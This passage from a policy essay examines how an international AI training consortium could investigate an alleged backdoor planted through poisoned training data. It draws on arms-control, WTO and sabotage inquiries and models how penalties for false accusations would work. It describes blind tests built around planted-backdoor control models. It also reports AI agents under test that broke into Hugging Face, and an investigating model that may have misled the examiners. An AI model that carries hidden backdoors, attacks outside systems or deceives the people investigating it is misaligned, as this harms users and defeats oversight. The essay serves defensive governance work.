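| Cleared experts report on it in private | High: B cannot offer an innocent explanation | Moderate: a few outsiders know, and one may talk |
| B receives a summary it can answer | Moderate: B can answer the allegation but cannot question the source | Moderate to high: the details may identify the source |

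The members can use more than one of these. Intelligence could open an inquiry by itself if the panel found it credible. To use it to support a finding, A would have to give B a summary and let cleared experts compare that summary with the original, so that A could not leave out the parts that helped B. The experts should get the original file rather than a transcript or translation, given what the CIA missed.

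There should also be a limit on how much of the case may depend on secret evidence. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain, which had detained foreign terrorism suspects largely on secret evidence, had denied a detainee a fair hearing if he received only general assertions and the decision rested solely or decisively on material he could not see. A similar limit would suit a consortium. If the logs identified the engineer and the same kind of examples had been found in three datasets, the intercepted message could complete the case against B's government. The message should not be enough if the only other evidence was that she worked in B's data centre.

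If A refused to give even a summary, the judges would have to rule on state responsibility without the message, and A would probably lose on that issue. The members could still withdraw the model and dismiss the engineer.

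## Who should examine the evidence?

Whatever rules of proof the members adopt, they will need a forensic panel to tell them what is in the model and the training record. The side that dislikes the findings will ask who the examiners were, who paid them and what they could see. Two inquiries into suspected sabotage at sea suggest that the answers matter a great deal.

### Two sabotage inquiries

On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea led the investigation and brought in specialists from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. In May the team announced that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. Its best evidence was a set of torpedo parts that a trawler had pulled from the seabed five days earlier.

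North Korea denied involvement and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea turned them away. China never accepted the findings. Russia sent naval experts to examine the evidence, but did not endorse the conclusion or publish their report. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who was responsible.

The foreign specialists made the investigation more credible than a purely South Korean one. But South Korea chose them after the sinking, and most came from countries that were already on its side. Sweden, the exception, endorsed only the findings relevant to its team's work and was not part of the separate intelligence group that traced the torpedo to a North Korean submarine. China and Russia might have rejected any report that blamed North Korea, but a team that included people they trusted would have made a rejection harder to justify.

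The Nord Stream gas pipelines, which run from Russia to Germany under the Baltic Sea, blew up on 26 September 2022. Denmark, Sweden and Germany each investigated, without Russia. Sweden refused to join a formal joint team because it did not want to share secret information. In March 2023 Russia asked the Security Council to set up an international inquiry. Russia, China and Brazil voted in favour and the other 12 members abstained, so the proposal failed. Sweden closed its case in February 2024, saying it lacked jurisdiction. Denmark closed its own later that month, after its police had concluded that the explosions were sabotage but saw too little basis for a criminal case in Denmark.

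Germany continued its investigation, and a trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). Prosecutors say that the defendant, Serhii Kuznietsov, led a group that sailed from Rostock in a yacht rented with forged identity papers and set off at least four bombs. He denies involvement, according to NV's *Ukrainian soldier Serhii Kuznetsov appears in Hamburg court over 2022 pipeline explosions* (2026). His lawyers also argue that the sabotage may not have been a crime, according to The Irish Times' *Nord Stream pipeline sabotage may not have been a crime* (2026). A second suspect is fighting extradition from Croatia.

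By early December the court had held almost a third of its planned hearings. *Следствие подвели* (Бойков and Костина, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that the trial should last until June 2027 and that the judges have not set a date for the verdict. The court can convict Kuznietsov without deciding whether Ukraine's government was responsible, which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denies. Russia blames American and British intelligence. More than four years after the explosions, no body that all these governments accept has examined the evidence.

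The advantage of separate inquiries is that they don't automatically share each other's mistakes. But the three countries never produced a common account that others could check. A consortium could have several teams examine the same files independently and then publish their results together.

### Choosing examiners before there is a dispute

After one member accuses another, both will judge a proposed examiner by whom she is likely to favor. The members should therefore agree on a list of examiners before training starts. Under a useful rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, states receive the names of inspectors in advance and can reject any of them at that point, but cannot remove anyone from the team after receiving notice of an inspection.

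A consortium might keep a list of 30 examiners and let each member strike two names a year. When a dispute arose, the consortium would draw the panel by lot from the remaining names. The limit matters because a member planning to tamper would want to remove the best examiners first.

Under the WTO's rules for expert review groups, citizens of the disputing states cannot serve unless both sides agree or the necessary expertise is unavailable elsewhere, and those states' officials cannot serve at all. The ICJ went further in the Corfu Channel case by choosing naval experts from three uninvolved countries. If members A and B of a five-member consortium were in dispute, the WTO's rule would exclude their citizens but allow an official from C, even if C always votes with B. The members should therefore exclude officials of all five governments.

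### Experts who judge their own work

An examiner from a neutral country can still have a stake in the answer. This happened in the follow-up to the WTO dispute over beef hormones. After losing in 1998, the Europeans carried out a new risk assessment and adopted a revised ban in 2003. The United States and Canada kept their trade sanctions, and the Europeans challenged the sanctions.

The WTO panel appointed six scientists to advise it. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had served on JECFA, an international committee that evaluates the safety of food additives and drug residues. JECFA had assessed all six hormones in dispute, and the European assessment criticised the committee's work. Boisseau had chaired JECFA's 1999 session on three of the hormones, and Boobis had been one of its two rapporteurs.

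The panel kept the specialists on despite European objections. It did not want to lose internationally recognised experts, and it thought people who knew JECFA's work could explain it best. It also reasoned that scientists are used to revising their opinions when new evidence appears.

The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in its 2008 ruling in *US/Canada – Continued Suspension*. It accepted that both men were highly qualified, and said an expert may hold strong views. It also dismissed a complaint about Boobis's funding from drug companies, because the Europeans had not linked those companies to the hormones. But it held that the panel should not have asked the two men to evaluate an assessment that challenged their own. Boisseau, for instance, had measured the European work against JECFA's acceptable daily intakes, although the Europeans were disputing JECFA's approach. He answered 59 of the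 panel's 62 written questions and Boobis answered 45, while none of the other four scientists answered more than 31.

Under the ruling, disclosing a connection does not automatically disqualify an expert. The panel must check the facts and not appoint anyone whose independence is open to "justifiable doubts".

Partly because of these appointments, the Appellate Body threw out the panel's findings on the ban, but could not itself decide whether the ban was lawful. According to a WTO (2008) news item, the Europeans called the ruling one of the most important so far, even though their exports still faced sanctions. The panel had chosen its scientists two and a half years earlier, so the mistake wasted a lot of time for everyone.

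An engineer who designed the consortium's data filters would have the same problem as Boisseau. She could explain to the panel how the filters work, but she should not decide whether they failed to catch the 300 examples.

### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

Chemical weapons inspectors rely on outside laboratories that the OPCW vets. When inspectors take a sample, the inspected state may keep part of it or take a duplicate. If the sample leaves the site, at least two laboratories must analyse it.

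According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory in any member state can apply to do this work, but it must be accredited and pass regular proficiency tests. Designated laboratories must normally take a test every year. One laboratory prepares the test samples and another marks the results. In the test that OPCW (2022) describes, the first was Australian and the second Spanish. To keep its designation, a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests (OPCW, 2024). One that fails may lose its designation, and in the meantime receives no samples from real investigations.

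*Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, which describes a trial at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, explains that real samples arrive in a set of three unlabelled containers. One holds the authentic sample, one a control and one a blank. If a laboratory finds nerve agent in the blank, the OPCW will know that the laboratory has made a mistake.

Control samples can also cause disputes. In April 2018, after the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of BZ, a chemical agent other than the one blamed for the poisoning, in the samples. The OPCW replied that it had added a BZ precursor to the control sample. The laboratory had passed the test by finding the precursor, but anyone who distrusted the OPCW had only its word for where the substance came from.

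To prevent this argument, a consortium's organisers could write down which models are controls before the teams start work, and send every member a hash of that list. When the organisers later published the list, anyone could check that they had not changed it.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on a particular case. This protects the laboratories from pressure, but it also prevents the losing side from checking for conflicts of interest. The organisers of a tampering inquiry could keep the teams' names secret during the work and publish them with the results.

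### Hiding the suspect model among others

A model is easier to share than a chemical sample because every copy is identical, which a hash can confirm. The panel could seal one copy of the disputed model and the training record, then give the same files to three teams in different countries. The teams would not communicate until all had submitted their results.

Each team might also get eight unlabelled models: the disputed one, four clean ones and three with backdoors planted by the organisers. If a team flagged several clean models, the judges would give little weight to its accusation against B. If it missed the planted backdoors, its failure to find one in the disputed model would do little to help B. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, the searchers at first flagged every innocent model, and only the controls revealed how unreliable the searchers' judgements were.

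Four clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate, however. A team that wrongly flags 30% of clean models would still clear all four about 24% of the time, since 0.7^4 ≈ 0.24. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%, the organisers would need about 59 clean models without a single false alarm:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

Nobody would prepare 59 models for one dispute, but a yearly test with 12 clean models would supply 60 in five years. This is another reason to choose the examiners early, since each team would then have a record by the time A accused B. The eight models would be needed only to check that each team was performing as usual. A team that changed its methods would need to build a new record.

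The controls also have to resemble the disputed model, and training even one from scratch could cost billions of dollars. The organisers could instead start from the checkpoint saved just before the 300 examples entered the training data. They would continue training without the examples to make clean controls, and with other poisoned examples to make tampered ones. If the 300 examples arrived early in training, this would be unaffordable too, and the organisers might have to use smaller models, which would be a weaker test.

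Keeping the teams blind is also difficult because they may recognise a model that five governments use every day. The organisers could give all eight models harmless extra training so that none matched the public copy. But this might weaken a real backdoor, so the teams should afterwards examine an exact, labelled copy of the disputed model.

### What outside examiners of AI can see

Access limits what even a skilled team can find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At each higher level, auditors get more access and take less on trust.

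| Level | What auditors can examine | Duration | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2 | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, and staff | Months | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving them |
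| 3 | All models, training data and detailed logs | Years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and short-notice inspections | Continuous | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

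A tampering inquiry can't assume the host is honest, so it needs the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues call the fourth "treaty-grade" and suggest that US-China cooperation might require it. They estimate, very roughly, that either level would cost several million dollars a year. Even $5 million would be less than 0.1% of the $6.6 billion that the Oxford memo projects for a leading training run, so money is not the main obstacle. The members would have to build the logging and hardware checks into the data centre before training began.

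Examiners currently work on much weaker terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions they worked under.

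The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though they had initially planned for two. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, and its internal investigation. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and could ask for more data, but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

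OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models because the transcripts were too long for people to read in full. The model that did most of the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also powered some of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out having been misled by it.

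OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen that report beforehand and did not check its claims.

METR acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. The arrangement was still much better than no outside inquiry, and OpenAI became more generous as the work went on. But Member A would not accept a report on Member B if B had chosen the dates and could delete passages.

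According to The Decoder, METR wants a full investigation to include running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A consortium's founding agreement should give its panel the power to do all of this and the right to choose its own questions. B should have to persuade the judges before removing a secret from the report, and the published version should show where text was removed.

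### Too few neutral experts

The WTO panel in the hormones case found only six available scientists with extensive expertise in risk analysis, and each of them faced an objection from at least one party. Impartial experts may be even harder to find in AI because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it.

Suppose 200 people could lead a forensic team, and the rules exclude citizens of the five member states and anyone who has shares in a company with a stake or recently worked for one. If 60% are citizens of those states and 70% of the rest have such company ties, only 24 remain. Three teams of five would need 15 of them, and others would have to organise the test. If the citizenship rule excluded only citizens of A and B, who made up 25% of the 200, and 70% of the rest still had company ties, 45 people would remain. These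 percentages are guesses, but strict rules could easily leave too few people to do the work.

As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor of a company should own no shares in it, while other participants may own some if they disclose them. Recent employees of an AI company could do narrow technical tasks under somebody else's direction.

A consortium could also assign examiners according to how easily others can check each task. If an engineer with shares in B's chip supplier reruns a disputed training step, her shares hardly matter, because anyone with the same files and suitable hardware can repeat the step and compare the hashes. There is no similar check on her opinion that an accident is unlikely, so the panel should save its few neutral experts for judgements of that kind.

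A and B could also each send an expert to watch the tests and repeat them. If B's own expert reproduced the backdoor, B would find it hard to dismiss the result as biased. South Korea gave up this advantage when it turned away North Korea's inspectors, although it had reason to fear that they would only obstruct the work.

In the longer run, the consortium could help create more examiners. The OPCW pairs experienced laboratories with ones still working towards designation, so their staff can train together. The consortium could similarly open its yearly test to universities in non-member countries and pay for their computing time.

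AI agents can do much of the searching, but using them creates conflicts of interest. The panel should not use the consortium's model to investigate itself, and a model from a company with a stake in the outcome is little better. The panel could give the same files to agents from two developers and compare their findings, including those on the controls.

### Findings without blame

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria was at first supposed to establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who had used them. The OPCW's report on the Skripal poisoning in spring 2018 also confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent without naming a culprit. That June, over Russia's objections, the member states gave the organisation the power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks, and it set up a separate team to do so.

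A forensic panel should likewise report its technical findings without assigning blame. It could report that the 300 examples entered the training data through the shared account on the night of 3 May, and that a copy of the model trained without them has no backdoor. A member that doubts B's guilt could accept both findings and agree to withdraw the model. If the panel wrote that B had sabotaged the model, the same member might reject the whole report.

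The panel should publish its test plan before it opens the files, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing tests to fit a result. Its report should state how each team performed on the controls and list any access that B refused. B should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, and its comments and the panel's replies should be on the record.

The examiners should also say where they disagree, because the judges need to know. The WTO panel in the hormones case consulted its scientists individually to hear minority views, though the Europeans later complained that the answers were irreconcilable. If two teams think the 300 examples came from a person and the third thinks a faulty script could have produced them, the judges can ask the third team to show the script.

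## What deters false accusations without silencing true ones?

The forensic panel may investigate Member A's accusation, find nothing and close the case. If A knew that the accusation was false, it may still be satisfied, because an inquiry can benefit the accuser whatever it finds. The consortium therefore needs some way to penalize lying, but anything that deters a liar may also deter a member with a real suspicion that it can't yet prove.

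### What a failed accusation can earn

A may accuse an innocent Member B because it wants the inquiry to delay B and expose B's secrets. The other members may also trust B less afterwards, and when they next vote on a host, they may remember the accusation better than the outcome. Or A may want to leave the consortium. If the founding agreement makes a departing member forfeit its money unless another member has broken the rules, A has little to lose by alleging sabotage.

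Accusations can also draw attention away from the accuser. In 2025 Russia said it had found evidence of Ukrainian chemical munitions in Illinka, a village under Russian occupation, and asked the OPCW to circulate it. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, thought Russia probably wanted to distract from evidence that its own forces were using chemical weapons. Even if that was the motive, a government can accuse another for selfish reasons and still be telling the truth.

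### Abusive, or only unproven?

A failed accusation is poor evidence that the accuser lied. If the panel can confirm only 40% of true accusations, six out of ten members who are right about the tampering will lose. To find that A abused the process, the panel needs evidence about what A knew when it filed. It might find that A's engineers never saw the behaviour they described, that A left out the tests in which the model behaved normally, or that A's officials had discussed which week an inquiry would hurt B most. The last would prove only a bad motive, so it shouldn't be enough without one of the others.

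An accuser could be required to sign a statement of its doubts, as well as hand over every test it ran. The statement would make abuse easier to judge. An accuser that did so honestly could not be guilty of abuse merely because it was wrong. The United States warned the IAEA that it could not confirm the Niger reports, and under such a rule that warning would have counted in its favour.

### What existing rules do about abuse

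The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to refrain from "unfounded inspection requests". After a challenge inspection, the Executive Council must consider whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. Both states may take part in this review. If the Council finds abuse, it has to examine whether the accuser should bear any of the inspection's "financial implications", but it doesn't have to charge the accuser.

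The test-ban treaty is more specific. According to *Article IV*, the US analysis of its verification rules, the treaty's Council can impose penalties if it rejects an inspection request or stops an inspection because the request was frivolous or abusive. It can charge the accuser for the preparations the treaty's staff have made and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council. The Council doesn't need the full membership's approval for any of these penalties.

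Neither treaty mentions compensation for the accused. The test-ban treaty's bill would cover the staff's preparations, which could cost far less than a host loses when an inquiry forces it to stop training.

WTO law is more lenient still. Under its dispute rules, governments are expected to consider whether a case would be fruitful before bringing it, and to take part in good faith. There is no fine for a bad claim, and each side pays its own lawyers. This is tolerable partly because a government gains so little from a false complaint. A WTO panel can't enter the accused government's offices, and the disputed trade measure normally stays in place while the panel works.

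Arbitral tribunals that hear investors' claims against states can be much tougher, and can make the loser pay the winner's costs. In 2009, one ordered Europe Cement, a Polish company that said it owned shares in two Turkish electricity firms, to pay Turkey about $3.9 million in costs. The company had never produced the original share certificates, and the tribunal concluded that its claim of ownership appeared to be fraudulent. Turkey also wanted compensation for the harm to its reputation, but the tribunal thought that its published reasons and the costs order were remedy enough.

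These tribunals can also order security for costs, which means making a claimant guarantee in advance that it can pay if it loses. The purpose is to ensure payment, not to punish the claimant. In 2014 a tribunal ordered RSM, an American oil company suing Saint Lucia, to guarantee $750,000, partly because RSM had failed to pay costs in earlier cases.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on abuse of challenge inspections have never been tested, because no state has ever requested such an inspection. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed this for the period from 1997, when the convention took effect, to July 2025. Nor had any state requested the convention's other formal procedure, an investigation of alleged use.

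States that suspect violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention don't always request an inspection. Tucker (2002) noted in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention without asking for one. By May 2024, Russia and Ukraine had each accused the other of using chemical weapons. The OPCW called the information from both sides "insufficiently substantiated" and said neither had requested an investigation, according to Kyiv Independent's *OPCW both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated*.

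Sudan is the latest example. In April 2025 the United States determined that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024. It then imposed sanctions, and added more in July 2026, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). Sudan set up a national committee, which reported finding no evidence. The American ambassador replied that a domestic inquiry was no substitute for independent verification. Sudan complained that the United States had ignored its offers to let American experts check.

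Several states have formally asked Sudan for clarification, and The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026) quotes former OPCW officials who want an investigation. Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the Executive Council was still examining the allegations at the end of November. There are still no reports that any state has requested a challenge inspection.

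#### Why states hold back

The OPCW's explanation is that states have found other ways to get help. Over the past decade they have asked it for improvised missions, including in Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. In 2024 it sent a team to Ukraine, which handed over samples that turned out to contain tear gas (OPCW, 2025). But the inspectors went to the country that had asked for them, and such a visit does little for an accuser that wants someone else's buildings inspected.

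Diplomats also regard a challenge inspection as a hostile act. The U.S. State Department (2024) calls a request for one an "escalatory step" and prefers to try diplomacy first. Tucker adds that an accuser may worry about exposing its intelligence sources or about a retaliatory inspection of its own sites. In the early 2000s John Bolton, then a senior American arms-control official, gave another reason, calling the OPCW "a very troubled organization", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. May Request Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*. But the organisation's leadership crisis at the time can't explain why challenge inspections have gone unused for almost three decades.

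Fear that an inspection would find nothing definite probably explains more. An inspection lasts at most 84 hours unless the accused agrees to extend it, and Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun". Chlorine is particularly difficult because people everywhere use it to treat water. One former OPCW investigator told The National that the material on Sudan was consistent with a weapons programme but did not establish that anyone had used the weapons. If inspectors found nothing definite in Sudan, Sudan would announce that they had cleared it, and the American sanctions would be harder to defend. The United States could impose those sanctions on its own finding, so it had little to gain from requesting an inspection.

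Disuse also makes a challenge inspection more likely to fail. Nobody has run one before, so the first will be harder to run. By May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had not supplied information on radio frequencies for the team.

None of these accounts mentions fear of a penalty for abuse. The penalty might still have deterred someone, but states seem to have had enough other reasons to stay silent. A consortium that worried only about liars could easily end up with an inspection procedure that honest members never use.

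### Why a deposit cannot do both jobs

Taking a deposit from every accuser and keeping it if the accusation fails is an obvious but flawed way to discourage liars. A small model with invented figures shows the problem.

Suppose an honest accuser is 30% sure that tampering occurred. The panel confirms 40% of true accusations and wrongly confirms 2% of false ones. A confirmed accusation is worth 10 to the accuser, and a failed one is worth nothing. The honest accuser's chance of success is

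0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.134.

If the deposit is *D*, accusing is worth 0.134 × 10 − 0.866 × *D* on average. That is positive only if

*D* < 1.34 / 0.866 ≈ 1.5.

A liar knows that its accusation is false, so it has only a 2% chance of success. But it gains 3 from the inquiry itself, whatever the panel finds. Lying is therefore worth 3 + 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × *D*, which is negative only if

*D* > 3.2 / 0.98 ≈ 3.3.

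A deposit of 1 deters neither accuser, a deposit of 2 deters only the honest one, and a deposit of 4 deters both. No deposit size deters only the liar, because the liar has more to gain and loses the deposit only slightly more often (98% of the time, compared with 87% for the honest accuser).

#### Punishing abuse instead of failure

Now suppose the accuser pays nothing for failing, but pays a penalty *P* if the judges find that it abused the process. They reach that finding for 50% of liars and, by mistake, for 3% of honest accusers. The liar stays away if

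3.2 − 0.50 × *P* < 0, or *P* > 6.4,

and the honest accuser still comes forward if

1.34 − 0.03 × *P* > 0, or *P* < 44.7.

Any penalty between about 6.4 and 44.7 stops the liar without silencing the honest accuser. The range is this wide because the judges punish the liar about 17 times as often as the honest accuser. The liar has 3.2 to gain and the honest accuser 1.34, so some penalty would work as long as the judges punished the liar more than about 2.4 times as often (3.2 / 1.34). With the deposit, the ratio was only about 1.1 (0.98 / 0.866), too low for any amount to work.

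### What breaks the model

The range from 6.4 to 44.7 looks comfortable, but a single change can close it.

| What changes | The liar stops above | The honest accuser stops above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 | 44.7 |
| Judges catch only 5% of liars | 64 | 44.7 |
| Judges wrongly condemn 25% of honest accusers | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| The inquiry is worth 25 to the liar | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Accusing costs the honest accuser 1.2 in exposed secrets | 6.4 | 4.7 |

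After any of the four changes, no penalty deters false accusations without also deterring true ones. If the other members, rather than an independent tribunal, decided what counted as abuse, they might condemn 25% of honest accusers. In a group of five, B's allies would have a strong motive to call a failed accusation malicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty both give this decision to a council of member states, and a small consortium shouldn't copy them.

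The change in the last row may best fit challenge inspections. The honest accuser's expected gain is only 1.34, so if exposing a source and risking retaliation cost it 1.5 instead of 1.2, it would lose money on average by accusing, and abolishing the penalty would not change that. The consortium would have to lower the cost of accusing, for instance by protecting sources or paying for the inquiry.

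Other changes would make even a deposit workable. If the panel could confirm 80% of true accusations, a deposit between about 3.3 and 3.4 would deter the liar but not honest accusers, though nobody could set one that precisely. Reducing what a liar gains would help more. If a confidential inquiry, limited to one night's logs, were worth 1 to the liar instead of 3, any deposit between about 1.2 and 1.5 would work. It would also help to some extent if honest accusers valued the inquiry because they wanted to know whether their model was safe.

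### How much proof of abuse?

The judges also have to decide how certain they must be before they call an accusation abusive. The threshold formula weighs the costs of the two possible errors in the case at hand. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) argues instead that a standard of proof should depend on how it changes people's behaviour before any case begins. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that might look harmful to a court. The best standard therefore need not be close to 50%, and it depends on how many acts of each kind there are, how large the penalty is, and how much effort goes into catching offenders.

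For a charge of abuse, the harmful act is lying and the useful act is making an honest accusation that may fail. Suppose a low standard of proof leads the judges to condemn 80% of liars and 20% of honest accusers. A penalty between 4 and 6.7 then deters liars without deterring honest accusers. If a high standard leads the judges to condemn 20% of liars and 0.5% of honest accusers, the penalty must be above 16 but can go as high as 268 before honest accusers give up. The high standard leaves far more room for error in setting the penalty and punishes far fewer honest accusers, but the members need a penalty large enough to deter lying even when most liars escape it.

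Under Kaplow's approach, a penalty that worked perfectly would deter every liar, so the only accusers left to punish would be honest ones. The rule would have deterred false accusations as intended, yet every finding of abuse would be wrong. That is hard to accept if the finding calls a government a liar, and it is a good reason to prefer the high standard, to keep the penalty only moderately above the minimum that deters liars, and to let an accuser appeal.

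### Protecting an accuser from retaliation

An accuser may fear the accused more than the judges. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), a theoretical paper by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, considers an official who relies on reports from a witness. The witness may lie, and the person reported can threaten revenge. If the official acts every time the witness makes a report and never otherwise, the wrongdoer can infer from any action that the witness talked, so the threat works. The official can weaken the threat by sometimes acting without a report and sometimes not acting on one, because the wrongdoer then can't be sure why the official acted.

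Chassang later tested a related idea with Laura Boudreau and other economists at a garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers about harassment by their supervisors, and for some workers the survey randomly changed a proportion of "no" answers to "yes". These workers knew this, so a recorded "yes" no longer proved that a particular worker had complained. Reports of physical and sexual harassment rose sharply, and the economists could still estimate how common harassment was because they knew how many answers the survey had changed.

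A consortium could get a similar effect by inspecting its host at random. If the panel made four surprise inspections a year and A's complaint led to a fifth, B would have to guess which of the five came from a complaint. A liar would also gain less, because the other members would no longer assume that an inspection meant somebody suspected B. The panel would still know that A had complained, so the judges could punish A if it had lied.

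This protection has limits in a group of five. If the inspectors asked only about requests that mention A's electricity grid, B would know who had complained, so the inspectors would have to cover several topics at every visit. The protection would also be useless to a member that had already announced its suspicions on television, as A did.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel also warn against treating a lack of complaints as a lack of wrongdoing, since effective threats also keep people silent. Likewise, the absence of challenge inspections is not evidence that every member has obeyed the convention.

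### Which penalties would a state feel?

If judges catch half of all liars, the penalty must be at least twice what a liar expects to gain. If delaying a rival by a few weeks were worth $100 million to a liar, deterring the lie would take a penalty of more than $200 million, and some kinds of penalty can't be that large.

Members can adjust the size of a fine, and some of the money could go to B. But fines are hard to collect from governments, and a state that won't pay its ordinary membership dues is unlikely to pay a fine for lying. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its dues.

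Refusals to pay would also distort the model if only liars refused. Suppose liars pay one fine in ten, while honest accusers always pay. The fine would then have to exceed 64 to deter a liar, but an honest accuser would stop accusing at 44.7. The consortium can solve this by taking the money first, as tribunals do with security for costs. Every accuser would post a bond, and the consortium would return it unless the judges found abuse. Unlike the failed deposit, the bond would be returned to an honest accuser that lost its case. Even a refundable $200 million might be too much for a poor member to tie up, so the consortium could instead hold part of the accuser's future computing time, which all members want and the consortium already controls.

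Suspending a liar's right to file accusations doesn't require collecting anything, but it won't deter a member that planned to lie only once and then leave. It may also expose the suspended member to real sabotage, since others would know it couldn't complain. That member should therefore still be able to pass evidence to the panel, which could open an inquiry on its own authority. Suspending voting rights instead avoids that danger. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". Syria had lost them in 2021 for using chemical weapons, not for a false accusation, and got them back only after its government had fallen, so the suspension apparently did little to change that government's mind.

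Reciprocal inspection requires an accuser to open its own facilities too. It seems a fitting response to a member that lies to see a rival's secrets. But if it applied automatically to every accuser, it would burden honest members and liars equally, making it even worse than a deposit at telling them apart. It would also write the retaliation that Tucker thought was already discouraging states into the agreement. It makes more sense as a penalty for proven abuse, but only against a member with something worth inspecting. B has the training computers, and A may have nothing comparable.

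Publication is the easiest penalty to impose and the hardest to evade. The judges would publish their finding of abuse with the evidence for it, so that B could show other governments that it had been wronged. A government that needs other states to believe its next accusation would have a lot to lose, but one that is already widely distrusted, or that was speaking mainly to its own voters, may barely notice. Publication could therefore supplement a bond but not replace it. It is also the hardest penalty to undo if the accuser was honest, since the consortium can refund money after a successful appeal but can't make people forget what they read, so the judges should wait until the time for an appeal has passed before they publish.

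## How would the rules work together in one case?

No AI consortium has a procedure for handling Member A's accusation. But rival states already share the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, under treaties with dispute clauses. Those clauses are a starting point, though they leave out most of what A and B would need.

### What the space station and ITER treaties provide

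The space station's partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states. Under their *Agreement concerning cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998), partners in a dispute consult each other, either through their space agencies or between governments. If that fails, they may try conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form they agree on. An accused partner can therefore avoid a ruling by not agreeing to arbitration.

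The partners also waive most claims against each other for damage, so that nobody sues over an accident. The waiver does not cover "willful misconduct". A partner that wants compensation for sabotage therefore has to show intent, but the agreement does not specify how strong the proof must be.

A separate rule covers individuals. If someone on board damages another partner's part of the station, that partner can ask the suspect's government for consultations. The partner may then prosecute the suspect itself if, within 90 days, the suspect's government either consents or fails to give an assurance that it will send the case to its own prosecutors.

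The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006) reproduces the ITER agreement, whose members include the United States, Russia and China. The agreement adds deadlines for mediation. If consultation fails, either side can ask for mediation by the chair of ITER's Council, or by a representative of an uninvolved member if the chair comes from one of the two sides. The mediator must hold a meeting within 30 days, finish within another 60, and then recommend a solution, which neither side has to accept.

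Every two years, ITER's Council also appoints an independent assessor who can question staff and read any relevant records, which is the kind of access a forensic panel would need. But the assessor judges only whether ITER's management has been sound. ITER must also obey French law on protection from "acts of malevolence", and Council decisions on that subject need the consent of the host party, the European Atomic Energy Community. A similar consent rule in a consortium would give Member B a veto over security decisions about its own data centre.

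The articles of these two agreements set no burden of proof, standard of proof or fact-finding body for sabotage claims. This became a problem for the space station after its crew found a 2-millimetre hole in a docked Russian capsule in August 2018. Russia ran the investigation because it had built the capsule (Fortune, 2018). A former employee of the manufacturer told Russian media that a technician there had once drilled through a hull by accident and hidden the hole with epoxy.

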